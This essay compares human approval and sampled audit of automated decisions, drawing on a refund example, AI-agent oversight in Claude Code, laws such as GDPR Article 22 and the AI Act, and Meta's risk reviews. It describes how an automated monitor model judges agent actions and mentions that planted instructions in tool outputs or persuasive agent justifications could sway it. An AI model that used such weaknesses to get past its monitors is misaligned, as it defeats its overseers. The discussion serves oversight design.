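# Human Approval or Human Audit of Automated AI Decisions, and Widening Automation in Stages

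## Ways for people to oversee automated decisions

Human oversight of automated decisions means that people check a computer system's decisions and correct its mistakes. Such systems now assess benefit claims and credit applications and sort job candidates. AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, also write software and run commands on their users' computers. Under *approval*, a person accepts or rejects a decision before it takes effect. Under *audit*, decisions take effect at once, and a person later examines some of them, usually a sample, along with the safeguards around them. People who design and regulate these systems disagree about which method to rely on, and about whether an organisation may begin with approval and move towards audit as the system proves reliable.

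### One wrong decision under four arrangements

Suppose an online retailer uses an AI system to decide refund claims. The system makes 10,000 decisions a day, and 1% of them, or 100, are wrong, meaning it pays a claim it should have refused or refuses one it should have paid. In one of these 100 cases, a customer writes that his laptop never arrived and asks for his $400 back. The system decides to pay without opening the courier's file, which contains his signature for the parcel.

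With approval before effect, the laptop claim waits in a queue until a member of staff has checked it and the proposed payment. If she opens the courier's file and rejects the payment, no money has moved, so there is nothing to undo. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, argues in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that oversight can matter most at this stage, while an operator can still step in. However, approval requires labour and causes delay. At one minute per claim, 10,000 claims a day take about 167 hours to read, a full day's work for 21 people, and the 9,900 correct decisions wait in the same queue as the wrong ones.

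Escalation sends a person only some of the cases. The retailer might have the system send staff every claim above $300 and any claim for which it computes a low confidence score. Suppose this selects 500 claims a day. A person then sees the laptop claim before payment, as under approval, and has time to spend five minutes on it. The other 9,500 decisions take effect without review. If only 40 of the day's 100 errors are among the 500, the other 60 go uncorrected even if the reviewer catches all 40.

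Escalation therefore works only as well as the method for selecting cases. Ordinary software can apply a rule about amounts, but a system's confidence is a less reliable basis. The EDPS warns against assuming that a system will hand over control when it meets an unusual case. It may register high uncertainty and carry on, particularly if nobody built in a mechanism for handing over. In the laptop case, the system couldn't see the file containing the evidence against the claim, so its confidence score might well have been high, and without the $300 rule nobody would have reviewed the claim.

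A third possibility is an *automated approver*, a second AI model that allows or blocks each decision in a person's place. It checks all 10,000 decisions within seconds, before they take effect. A person sees the laptop claim only if the second model blocks it and the retailer has arranged for someone to review blocked cases. If the second model allows the payment, the money goes out just as it would have without the check.

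Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses an automated approver in its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the approver is a second model, which reads the user's messages and the commands the agent wants to run. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations from what the approver reads, so that a persuasive but bad justification cannot sway the verdict. It also removes the outputs of the agent's tools, where an attacker might have planted instructions. As a result, if the agent proposes to cancel a job that the user never named, the approver cannot tell whether the agent looked the job up or made it up.

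Under audit, the retailer pays the $400 immediately. The next morning, an auditor picks, say, 200 of the previous day's 10,000 decisions at random and reviews the full file for each. The laptop claim has a 2% chance of being among them. If it is, the auditor finds the error only after the money has gone out, and the retailer must try to recover it. On average, the sample will contain two wrong decisions, leaving another 98 unreviewed. But the auditor can find out what caused those two errors, which approvers spending a minute on each claim might never notice. If the system ignores courier files, engineers can fix that and search past payments for the same fault.

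### The terms, with numbers

Suppose the retailer goes back to requiring staff approval for every claim, and its staff stop 70 of the 100 wrong decisions but mistakenly reject 99 correct ones. The table gives a value for each term. The figures for scope apply to the version with the $300 rule and the confidence threshold.

| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | Share of all decisions that are wrong, before any review | 100 of 10,000, or 1% |
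| Catch rate | Share of wrong decisions that a reviewer, human or automated, stops or identifies | 70 of 100, or 70% |
| False alarm | A correct decision that a reviewer stops or marks as wrong | 99 of 9,900, or 1% of correct decisions |
| Control | Any step meant to prevent or detect wrong decisions | The rule that sends claims above $300 to staff |
| Scope | The set of decisions that the system may take without prior human approval | 9,500 claims a day |
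| Reversibility | How far, and at what cost, someone can undo a decision after it has taken effect | The retailer can put 80 of the 100 errors right later; in the other 20 the money is gone |

These staff approve 99% of the correct decisions, but more than half of their rejections (99 of 169) are mistakes. Correct decisions outnumber wrong ones by 99 to 1, so wrongly rejecting 1% of the correct ones produces more rejections than catching most of the wrong ones. Any reviewer of a fairly accurate system, human or not, faces this problem.

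Catching more bad decisions also means blocking more good ones. Anthropic runs its automated approver in two passes. The first is a fast yes-or-no filter tuned to err towards blocking, and the second is slower and reasons about whatever the filter flagged. The filter alone caught 93.4% of a set of dangerous actions from real sessions but blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. Adding the second pass cut false alarms to 0.4% but lowered the catch rate to 83%. At those rates, the filter alone would stop about 93 of the retailer's wrong refunds and 840 correct ones, while the two passes together would stop about 83 wrong refunds and 40 correct ones. There is no reason to expect the rates to carry over exactly, since they were measured on computer commands and the catch rates are based on only 52 dangerous actions.

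An error found late does less harm if the action can be reversed, and whether it can depends partly on how the system is designed. The *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) describes a proposal from Google Cloud for "agent undo stacks", which bundle an agent's actions so that an operator can reverse them as one unit. The retailer could more simply hold every payment for a day. An auditor who found the courier's signature in the morning could then still stop the $400 payment. For the 200 sampled claims, the audit would become a form of approval because it would take place before the money was sent.

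### Volume against the capacity to review it

Human approval has been the usual way to oversee AI agents. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveyed 21 agent systems in commercial or public use as of April 2026 and found that 15 asked the user to approve individual operations while the agent worked. The paper notes that a single request to reorganise one part of a program can set off dozens of approval prompts.

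AI output grows faster than the number of people able to read it. The clearest measurement comes from a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output per engineer with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 196,212 pull requests from 802 of the company's developers. Pull requests are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before they go in. By April 2026 the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, with 1.5 times as many reviewers. If the retailer grew in the same proportions, it would have 31,000 claims a day and about 31 approvers, and the time for each claim would fall from a minute to about half a minute.

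The software company relaxed its standard of review instead of letting the queue lengthen. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share that received a human review with a written comment fell from 39% to 21%, and the typical reviewer's approvals without comment roughly doubled. Quality did not visibly collapse, as the share of changes that developers later reversed stayed about level. He and colleagues caution that reversals are a coarse measure that misses outages and slow decay. They also regard the company, which gave its engineers AI tools without a spending limit, as an unusually favourable case for growth in output.

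*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports broadly similar evidence from outside that company, in public code projects from 224 organisations working on AI. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, human comments per thousand lines of reviewed code fell to 46% of their former rate for changes with no detectable AI use and to 36% for changes with traceable AI use. But people continued to formally review around 80% of the changes without detected AI use. As the researchers acknowledge, comments are an imperfect measure of attention. A reviewer may read closely and have nothing to add.

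Bengio and colleagues conclude that as AI agents carry out longer chains of actions, it becomes impossible for people to approve each one. They recommend requiring human approval at chosen checkpoints, based on the action's risk and reversibility, and using monitoring, batch review and AI assistance to oversee the other actions.

### Mixed arrangements, and approval in name only

Many systems already combine these arrangements. In Claude Code's auto mode, harmless operations on a fixed list, such as reading a file, go ahead unchecked. Edits inside the user's project also go ahead, because the user can inspect them later in the project's version history. An automated approver judges most of what remains, including commands that reach outside the project. If it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the system stops and escalates to a person. One session can include unchecked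 actions, later review, an automated approver and escalation. The retailer could similarly have an automated approver check all 10,000 claims, staff review the 500 that are escalated, and an auditor sample the other 9,500.

Systems that combine rules, AI models and human approval are starting to rely more on the model. In April 2026, Wang and colleagues wrote that no deployed system relied on an AI model alone to determine whether an action was safe. That August, Anthropic made its automated approver the default for new sessions on most of its subscription plans, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The system still uses rules and can escalate to a person, but the model alone now judges many consequential actions before they take effect. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

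An organisation may also require approval on paper but not get it in practice. Between 2016 and 2019 the Australian government ran Robodebt, a system that compared tax data with welfare recipients' declared income and issued debt notices where the two differed. Employees were formally responsible for reviewing the notices. According to the EDPS, many processed them without proper review, under targets that rewarded the number of notices issued over their accuracy. The EDPS argues that a decision is in effect automated when an operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it. If staff at the retailer click "approve" on every claim without opening it, their catch rate is zero. All 100 wrong decisions still take effect, but later than they would without approval, and the record shows that an employee approved them.

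It is hard to tell from the outside whether people are approving decisions by reflex. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, which Anthropic takes to suggest that many click without thinking. But most of those prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, as the company acknowledges, and even a perfect approver at the retailer would accept 99% of claims. Distinguishing careful review from reflexive approval therefore requires the catch rate, not just the approval rate. Some users give up approval openly, starting 25% of interactive sessions with the prompts switched off. Missing review records are also ambiguous. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reports that 61% of some 33,600 pull requests written by AI agents in popular code projects show no recorded review, but notes that a maintainer may have read them without leaving a record.

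### Four questions that divide the positions

Defenders of approval want a person to approve a decision before it takes effect, at least where the harm is serious. Defenders of audit would rather spend the same hours examining fewer cases properly and working on the controls. A third group would start with approval and widen the system's scope in stages as evidence accumulates. The three groups disagree on four questions.

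1. Do human approvers catch errors? The retailer's 21 approvers are worth their wages if they stop 70 of the 100 wrong refunds, and hard to justify if they stop 10.
2. What can a sample reveal, and what can anyone still repair once the auditor has found it? Two hundred claims a day may give a fair picture of common mistakes and miss a rare, ruinous one for months.
3. What must an audit verify? An auditor may find 200 correct refunds without learning whether the $300 rule was switched on all month.
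4. When does a good record justify a wider scope? After some number of clean weeks the retailer will want to raise its limit from $300 to $1,000, and its record so far comes almost entirely from smaller claims or from claims that a person checked.

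## The case for a person approving each decision

Defenders of approval usually start with irreversible harm. Staff can later correct 80 of the retailer's 100 wrong decisions a day, but they can't recover the money lost in the other 20. Approvers who stop 70% of wrong decisions would prevent about 14 of those 20, if they catch irreversible errors as often as the rest. An auditor who samples 200 of each day's 10,000 decisions would find an irreversible error only once every two or three days, too late to recover the money.

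For a retailer, 14 bad refunds a day may well cost less than the approvers' wages. The case for approving each decision is much stronger where a single mistake can injure a patient or take down a service that thousands of people use. This is presumably why Anthropic still wants users of its coding agent to review high-stakes infrastructure changes themselves.

Another argument is that a family deserves to have a person consider its circumstances when the state decides whether to investigate a parent for neglect or stop the family's benefits, even if a machine would make fewer mistakes. Green (2022) sets out this reasoning in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, although he also criticises the policies that rest on it. Some official decisions apply a fixed rule, such as an income limit, while others apply a standard, such as what counts as neglect. Standards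 require discretion because nobody can write a rule that covers every family's situation. Green argues that an algorithm cannot adapt to a case its designers did not foresee, because it follows rules settled in advance.

Green was writing mainly about tools that compute a risk score. Today's language models can read and respond to a free-text account of someone's circumstances, so the objection that automated tools are too rigid has weakened. But the claim that a person should do the judging does not depend on that objection, and an audit cannot satisfy it. Even if auditors establish that 99% of benefit refusals were correct, nobody will have looked at the case of an applicant whose file fell outside the sample. Green accepts, however, that governments may automate decisions guided by fixed rules, and checking whether a courier's file contains a signature is closer to such a decision than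 to a judgment about neglect.

Approval also gives an injured party someone to hold responsible. The approver can explain why she approved the decision, her employer or professional body can discipline her, and in some fields a court can find her liable. If no one approved the decision, the software vendor, the engineers who configured the system and the manager who bought it can each blame the others.

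### The physicians' objections in Utah

Utah is running a pilot in which an AI system from Doctronic handles requests to renew prescriptions. Physicians currently review its decisions, but the state says it eventually wants to let renewals go through without a physician's prior sign-off. In a June letter, the American College of Physicians (2026), which has 163,000 members, urged Utah's Medical Licensing Board to oppose that step.

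The college argues that a renewal is often less routine than it looks. The physician may need to consider new symptoms, laboratory results, side effects, interactions with other drugs and whether the patient is taking the medicine at all. Reviewing the request can also lead someone to notice that a patient is getting worse. On this view, even if a system correctly decides whether to continue a prescription, the patient could still lose something because no physician looked further. If the system decides wrongly, continuing or stopping the drug can do serious harm.

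Proponents of the pilot can point to high rates of agreement between the system and the physicians who review it. The college replies that agreement alone does not establish safety. It wants independent, peer-reviewed evidence on whether the system misses clinically significant problems, wrongly approves or refuses renewals, or serves some groups of patients worse than others. It also cites the fact that reviewers rejected some renewals the AI had approved, or asked for more information, as evidence that physicians are still needed. The rejections show that review changes outcomes, but not how often the physicians were right to intervene or how many bad renewals they let through.

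The college warns of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Clinicians who sign off the AI's renewals would be at risk of this bias too, so the warning is also a reason to doubt how much their approval protects patients.

The college wants clear lines of responsibility before anyone reduces physician review, and it wants developers to be accountable for how their models perform. It opposes autonomous renewals "unless and until" independent evidence shows them to be safe, effective and equitable, with appropriate physician oversight. Yet it also holds that AI should complement physicians' decision-making and never replace it, a condition that no safety data could meet. The college does not reconcile these two positions. A supporter of widening automation in stages could accept the demand for evidence but not the principle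 that AI should never replace physicians' decision-making.

### What the law requires

Legislators have turned these arguments into duties, although few of the resulting laws require a person to approve every decision.

| Law | Core requirement | Would a sampled audit satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 (EU) | People have a right not to face a significant decision "based solely on automated processing" | No, unless an exception applies, and even then not without further safeguards |
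| AI Act, Article 14 (EU) | People must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use | Not alone, because overseers must also be able to override and stop the system |
| Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (UK) | Organisations may automate most significant decisions if they provide safeguards | Yes in most cases, if people can also contest a decision and obtain human intervention |
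| SB 1120 (California) | Software may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity | No for denials; an insurer may automate approvals |
| HB 2175 (Arizona) | A medical director must review each denial on grounds of medical necessity before the insurer issues it | No for denials; an insurer may automate approvals |

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's general law on personal data, restricts automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone, such as the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, lists three exceptions: the person has expressly consented, the processing is necessary for a contract, or EU or national law authorises it. Under the consent and contract exceptions, the person can still obtain human intervention,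 give their side and contest the decision. A lender relying on either exception could therefore automate its refusals and audit a sample, provided that someone reviewed the case of any applicant who asked.

Lawyers disagreed for years about whether Article 22 prohibits automated decisions outside its exceptions or only gives individuals a right against them. *Article 22 GDPR on Automated Individual Decision-Making* (Thouvenin, Früh and Henseler, 2022) explains that an organisation breaks the law as soon as it automates such a decision under the first reading, but may continue until somebody invokes the right under the second. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that the article is a prohibition in December 2023, in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA. It also held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding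 whether to lend, so adding an employee at the end of the process does not necessarily take it outside Article 22.

Regulators have tried to define how much that employee must do. Green quotes guidance from the EU's data protection authorities that oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the outcome, and must consider all the relevant information along with the system's recommendation. Under some of the guidance, regulators should treat decisions as solely automated if reviewers agree with the system too often. This test works poorly when the system is accurate, because even a flawless reviewer would rarely disagree with it.

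Article 22 may soon change, because in November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting it as part of a package to simplify EU digital law. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would abandon the article's structure of a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) then welcomed an early compromise text in the Council, where national governments negotiate, because it appeared to drop the change. A revised text restated the right not to be subject to automated processing, with exceptions, according to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*. The Council announced its agreed position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (Council of the EU, 2026). Talks on the final law cannot begin until the European Parliament adopts its own position (Society for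 Computers and Law, *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*), so the existing article still applies.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies to high-risk systems, including many that employers use to select job candidates and public bodies use to assess benefit claims. The people overseeing such a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They do not generally have to approve each output. The main exception is remote identification from faces or other biometric data, where two people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. For other high-risk systems, an organisation might argue that it complies by sampling decisions throughout the day and keeping staff ready to intervene. Examining a sample a month later, with no means of stopping the system in between,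 would be much harder to defend.

Nobody has yet had to test that argument, because the duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but on 29 June 2026 the EU adopted an amending law that postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus On AI* reported during the negotiations that both Parliament and the Council wanted those dates.

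Britain has moved further from approval. Its 2025 act replaced Article 22 in UK law and allows organisations to make most significant decisions without "meaningful human involvement", though it keeps tighter restrictions on decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. Organisations must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, contest it and obtain human intervention. Green criticises this kind of safeguard for putting the burden on someone the decision has already harmed. Many people don't know they can ask for a review, or lack the means to pursue one, and the harm continues while they wait.

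The American insurance laws come closest to requiring a person to approve each decision, but they cover only decisions that go against the patient. California's law took effect in January 2025 and Arizona's in July 2026. This limit makes sense if the aim is to protect patients, because a wrongly denied claim may leave a patient without treatment, while a wrongly approved one costs the insurer money.

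Software has considerable influence even when a clinician signs every denial. Large American insurers maintain that AI never denies care. TechTarget's *Payers say AI doesn't deny care. The truth is more complex* quotes Stacie Sutter, an executive at a company that handles billing for hospitals and doctors, who accepts that this is technically true. But the software approves requests it classifies as simple and sends the rest to clinicians, so it determines which patients risk a denial. Sutter, whose clients oppose insurers in these disputes, argues that an important choice has been made before a clinician opens the file, but she does not claim that this biases clinicians.

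### Cover for bad systems and blame for operators

Green examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by automated means, fourteen stressed human discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful". He concludes that most research finds people unable to provide the oversight these policies expect. He also argues that the policies themselves cause harm, because the promise of a human check makes it easier to adopt a system that nobody should use.

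Green's main example is *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis*, which concerned COMPAS, a tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to be arrested again within two years. The Wisconsin Supreme Court acknowledged concerns about the tool's accuracy and fairness but allowed judges to consult it when sentencing, as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, because the scores are useful only if they can change sentences, and in that case the court's concerns remain. He thinks the court should have asked whether COMPAS was good enough to use rather than relying on the judges.

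Oversight can also shift blame downwards. Police in Detroit arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The three companies behind the technology and the police chief all blamed the investigators. The chief said that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed", though he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green agrees that the officers should have investigated properly, but holds the chief and the vendors more responsible because they chose to put such a system into use.

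In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish named this pattern after a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator takes the blame for a failure she had little control over, which protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it.

Elish's idea is a serious problem for the argument that approval gives people someone to hold responsible. Each of the retailer's 21 approvers handles about 476 claims a day, of which nearly five are wrong. At a catch rate of 70%, each approver lets through about seven wrong claims in a working week, all signed by her and none by the manager who allowed her a minute per claim. The American College of Physicians partly avoids this problem by asking for developers to be accountable as well, but most approval requirements concern only the person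 who makes the final decision.

### Green's alternative, institutional oversight

Green opposes letting governments run algorithms unsupervised. He proposes *institutional oversight*, in which an agency must justify using an algorithm before it assigns anyone to check it. He would prohibit some uses, including police facial recognition, however accurate the technology became. For other uses, the agency would explain in writing why the decision suits an algorithm and why this algorithm is reliable enough for the stakes. If the agency plans to have staff check the outputs, it must produce evidence that they can. Green suggests experiments with laypeople first and then with the practitioners who would do the job, followed by monitoring once the system is running.

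The agency would then publish its report, and could not use the algorithm until the public or an elected body had approved it. Green bases this proposal on an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the city council's approval before using surveillance technology.

The role Green would then give people depends on the decision and the algorithm. He would leave a decision entirely to people if it needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is unreliable. If it needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, he would leave it mainly to the algorithm and have people supervise at most, since too much human involvement could make the results worse. People could audit decisions in that supervisory role. In the remaining cases, people would decide by default, and the agency would add the algorithm only if research showed that it helped them.

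This proposal puts responsibility on the leaders who chose the system. It does less about individual errors, because a system that had passed public review would still make wrong decisions. The agency would still have to choose between catching them before they take effect and looking for them afterwards. The proposal is also hard to apply to companies, since a retailer doesn't need a council's approval for its refund software.

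### Redesigning approval

A defender of approval can accept much of Green's evidence and draw a different conclusion. If approvers have a minute per claim and a manager who dislikes delays, we can learn little from their failures about how well people would do under better conditions. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, calls review under such conditions "procedural theater" and urges governments to design the work around human judgment. Agencies would check that staff have enough time to scrutinise a case, still notice failures after long use of the system, and can override it in practice.

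Approvers who spend more time on each case will review fewer cases, unless the organisation hires more people. If the retailer's approvers reviewed only 2,000 of the 10,000 claims, they could spend five minutes on each and open the courier's file. The other 8,000 decisions would take effect without approval, so the retailer would need a good reason for leaving them out. Which decisions need approval depends on whom the approval is supposed to protect. The retailer could follow the American insurance laws and require approval only when the system proposes to refuse a customer. That would protect honest customers from wrongful refusals, but the retailer would pay the false claim for the laptop without review, because the system proposed to pay it.

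Green cites studies in which people used an algorithm better when they had to make a preliminary decision before seeing its suggestion. Deciding first takes longer than confirming a recommendation, which is another reason to send approvers fewer cases.

Approvers also need the authority to refuse. The EDPS observes that operators may avoid overriding a system because they fear the consequences if its output later proves correct. That fear would be reasonable at the retailer, where most rejections are mistakes. If managers there penalised every mistaken rejection, staff would soon reject almost nothing. The EDPS also describes the algorithm that England's exams regulator used to standardise grades in 2020, which gave about 40% of students lower results than their teachers had predicted. The regulator's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

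Green agrees that better design would help, but he doubts that it would be enough and treats the size of the improvement as an open empirical question. Organisations often adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to spot its mistakes, which is harder than making the prediction themselves. Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it. He would therefore require anyone who proposes human oversight, including a redesigned approval process, to show beforehand that it works.

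Passing it once would not guarantee that approvers still had the time and authority a year later. In *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on a European Commission discussion forum, Phiri (2026) gives the example of a clinician who overrides an AI recommendation. Phiri suggests that many organisations could show six months later that the override took place, but far fewer could show what the clinician saw or whether she was still able to intervene.

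## The case for auditing in place of approval

Defenders of audit start from the fact that many approvers have too little time to review decisions properly. People can consider only so many decisions carefully in a day, and when every decision needs approval, most of their attention goes to decisions that were already correct. The retailer's 21 approvers together work about 167 hours a day and spend about 165 of them on correct decisions.

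If the retailer gave the same 167 hours to auditors, they could spend half an hour on each of 200 randomly chosen claims. That would take 100 hours, leaving 67 for tracing the causes of errors and getting engineers to fix them. On the first day, the auditors would find about two wrong decisions, both of which would already have taken effect, while approvers would have stopped 70. The audit is worthwhile only if it lowers the system's error rate.

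Now suppose that a single fault, paying claims without opening the courier's file, causes 25 of each day's 100 errors. Each approver would see about one of these a day among about 475 other claims. Even if she rejected it, she would have little reason to think that her colleagues were seeing the same problem. Over five days the auditors would have a better than 90% chance of finding at least one, and half an hour is long enough to investigate why the system missed the signature. Once engineers fix the fault, all 25 errors a day stop. Approvers would catch 17 or 18 of them a day, and would have to keep doing so for as long as the fault lasted.

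But the auditors would have to remove the causes of 70% of all errors to match the approvers overall. That is realistic if a few faults produce most of the mistakes, but not if every mistake has its own cause. A random sample may take months to reveal a rare fault. The comparison also assumes that approvers catch 70% of errors, and the people in Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers caught far less.

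Claude Code provides some evidence that people ration their attention. According to Anthropic, users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before it starts work, but only 3% of its requests for permission to take a specific action, such as running a command. The gap suggests that people engage more readily with one substantial question than with many small ones. It does not prove that they catch more mistakes in plans, because a user may reject a good plan simply because she would rather do the job another way.

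Many users also turn off some approval requests altogether. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking. Many of these rules cover every Python program, which in practice lets the agent run nearly anything. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same habit among a sizeable minority of users inside OpenAI. Nobody approving commands one at a time could have noticed this habit, because the rules stop the requests from appearing. Both companies found it by looking across many users at once, which is the kind of discovery defenders of audit have in mind.

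### Meta's product risk reviews

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, has moved from approval towards audit in its reviews of new features before launch. Under the old system, risk assessors had to approve a feature before it could reach users. Meta's *Privacy Progress Update* describes the privacy reviews. A team of privacy experts from across the company assessed how a project would use people's data and whether anything had to change before launch, applying principles such as collecting no more data than the stated purpose requires. If they and the product team disagreed, the dispute went to senior product and policy staff and ultimately to the chief executive. Meta reviewed an average of 1,400 products, features and data practices a month this way, and had already automated part of the work by drawing on past reviews of similar projects. Other reviewers considered whether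 a feature might harm minors or spread misleading content.

In May 2025, Allyn and Bond reported for NPR, in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*, that Meta would soon automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. They had obtained internal documents describing the new process. A product team fills in a questionnaire about its project and in most cases receives an "instant decision", which lists the risks and the requirements the team must meet. The team itself verifies that it has met them before launch. People still review some projects, such as those that involve new risks, but no longer by default. The product team decides whether to ask for a human review. If the 90% figure applied to the 1,400 monthly privacy reviews, people would assess about 140 projects a month and the system would handle the other 1,260.

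Meta told NPR that it was automating only "low-risk decisions" and still used human expertise for "novel and complex issues". But the documents showed that the company was considering automation for sensitive subjects, including AI safety, risks to young people and violent content. Meta responded to the worry that the system would let harmful features through by saying that it audits the automated decisions on projects that no person has assessed. Allyn and Bond give no figures for how many decisions Meta audits or how often the auditors disagree with the system.

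After a few days of criticism, Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, disputed the reporting in a discussion hosted by IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists. "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta," he said. He confirmed the questionnaire and the instant decisions, but said that people write the rules ahead of time and software applies them. For instance, software might check a new product against a fixed set of rules on deleting data. If the automated review flags an issue or encounters one that the rules do not cover, a person takes over.

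If Sherman's description is accurate, these decisions are well suited to an audit. A bad rule produces the same error every time, so an auditor who finds one wrong decision has probably found dozens, and fixing the rule corrects them all. But the software can only apply its rules to what the product team wrote in the questionnaire. If the team forgets to mention that teenagers will use a feature, the software may apply its rules correctly and still reach the wrong decision. An auditor who read only the questionnaire would miss the error, so she would have to examine the feature itself.

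Meta also cut the number of people doing this work. The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025) relays a New York Times report on the cuts, most of which fell on staff who reviewed projects for privacy and integrity risks. In a memo, Michel Protti, the chief privacy officer for Meta's products, wrote that replacing "bespoke, manual reviews" with a more consistent automated process had produced more accurate results. Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* quotes the company telling employees that "we don't need as many roles". In Meta's case, this weakens the argument from scarce attention, which assumes that an organisation will use the hours it saves for better scrutiny. Meta used at least some of them to cut staff.

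Protti's *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (March 2026) describes the new system more fully. Meta now conducts tens of thousands of risk and compliance reviews a year, and it wants manual processes to be "the fallback — not the default". AI fills in much of the paperwork, identifies the requirements that apply to a product and scans proposals and code for problems while engineers are still writing them. Finding problems at that stage is an advantage over the old reviews, since a half-built feature is usually easier to change than a finished one.

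Protti writes that in most cases AI does a first pass while experts are "double checking for accuracy" and focusing on the hardest problems. He does not say whether they check decisions before the product launches, which would be approval, or afterwards, which would be audit. He also does not say what share of decisions they check. He calls the results "clear" but gives no error rate.

Meta does not appear to have published any results from the audits it described to NPR. Its *Privacy Progress Update* mentions an internal audit team and an independent assessment of the privacy programme. A Federal Trade Commission order requires the assessment every two years, according to the Center for Digital Democracy (2025). The update does not give findings from either the audit team or the assessment, so outsiders must take Meta's word that the audits take place and cannot judge what they have found.

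Meta has published figures for other automated decisions. Nagappan (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, describes a system called RADAR, which reviews changes to Meta's software and puts those that pass its checks into use. It has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and put more than 331,000 into use. Engineers later reversed RADAR-reviewed changes at one-third the rate of other changes, and the rate of production incidents was one-fiftieth that of other changes. However, RADAR is meant for changes that already look low-risk, which would probably have caused less trouble whoever reviewed them, so these comparisons are limited evidence of how well it reviews. For content moderation, The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* reports Meta's claim that its language models make 13% fewer errors than people and catch 10% more violations. An insider quoted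 in the same article says the models still remove harmless posts and that there is too little oversight.

Product risk reviews are harder to score than software changes. If a software change breaks something, engineers usually find out and reverse it. A feature that exposes teenagers to harm may take months to show its effects, and perhaps nobody will trace them back to a questionnaire. Meta could still publish how many automated decisions its auditors re-examined and how many of those they would have made differently.

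### Objections to Meta's change

Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told Allyn and Bond that most product managers and engineers "are not privacy experts". He said the company does not evaluate them mainly on privacy or give them incentives to prioritize it. Meta judges product teams partly on how fast they launch. Krieger said some past self-assessments had become box-ticking exercises that missed significant risks. He accepts that Meta could streamline its reviews by automating, but thinks their quality will suffer if automation goes too far.

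His objection is mostly that, under the new process, the people who supply the information and can call for help have a reason to want a quick answer. An audit could make up for some of this if the auditors worked independently of the product teams and those teams expected to be caught giving bad answers, much as random tax inspections encourage people to fill in their returns honestly. It would do little if teams faced no consequences for bad answers.

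An anonymous former executive argued that launching more products with less scrutiny makes Meta less likely to prevent harm. This is again the argument from irreversible harm, and it is strong for a company with billions of users. A feature can reach them all before an audit can be scheduled, and withdrawing it doesn't undo a disclosure of private messages. Another former employee called the change almost self-defeating, because outside scrutiny of Meta's launches regularly finds problems the company should have taken more seriously. A current employee familiar with the reviews called it "fairly irresponsible" because reviewers provide a human view of how things can go wrong.

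Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, partly defended the plan. She told Allyn and Bond that a company that wants both speed and quality has to use more AI, because people can only do so much so quickly, but that people still need to check the systems. The European Union may see less of the change, because an internal announcement said Meta's Irish headquarters would still handle decisions and oversight for products and user data in the EU.

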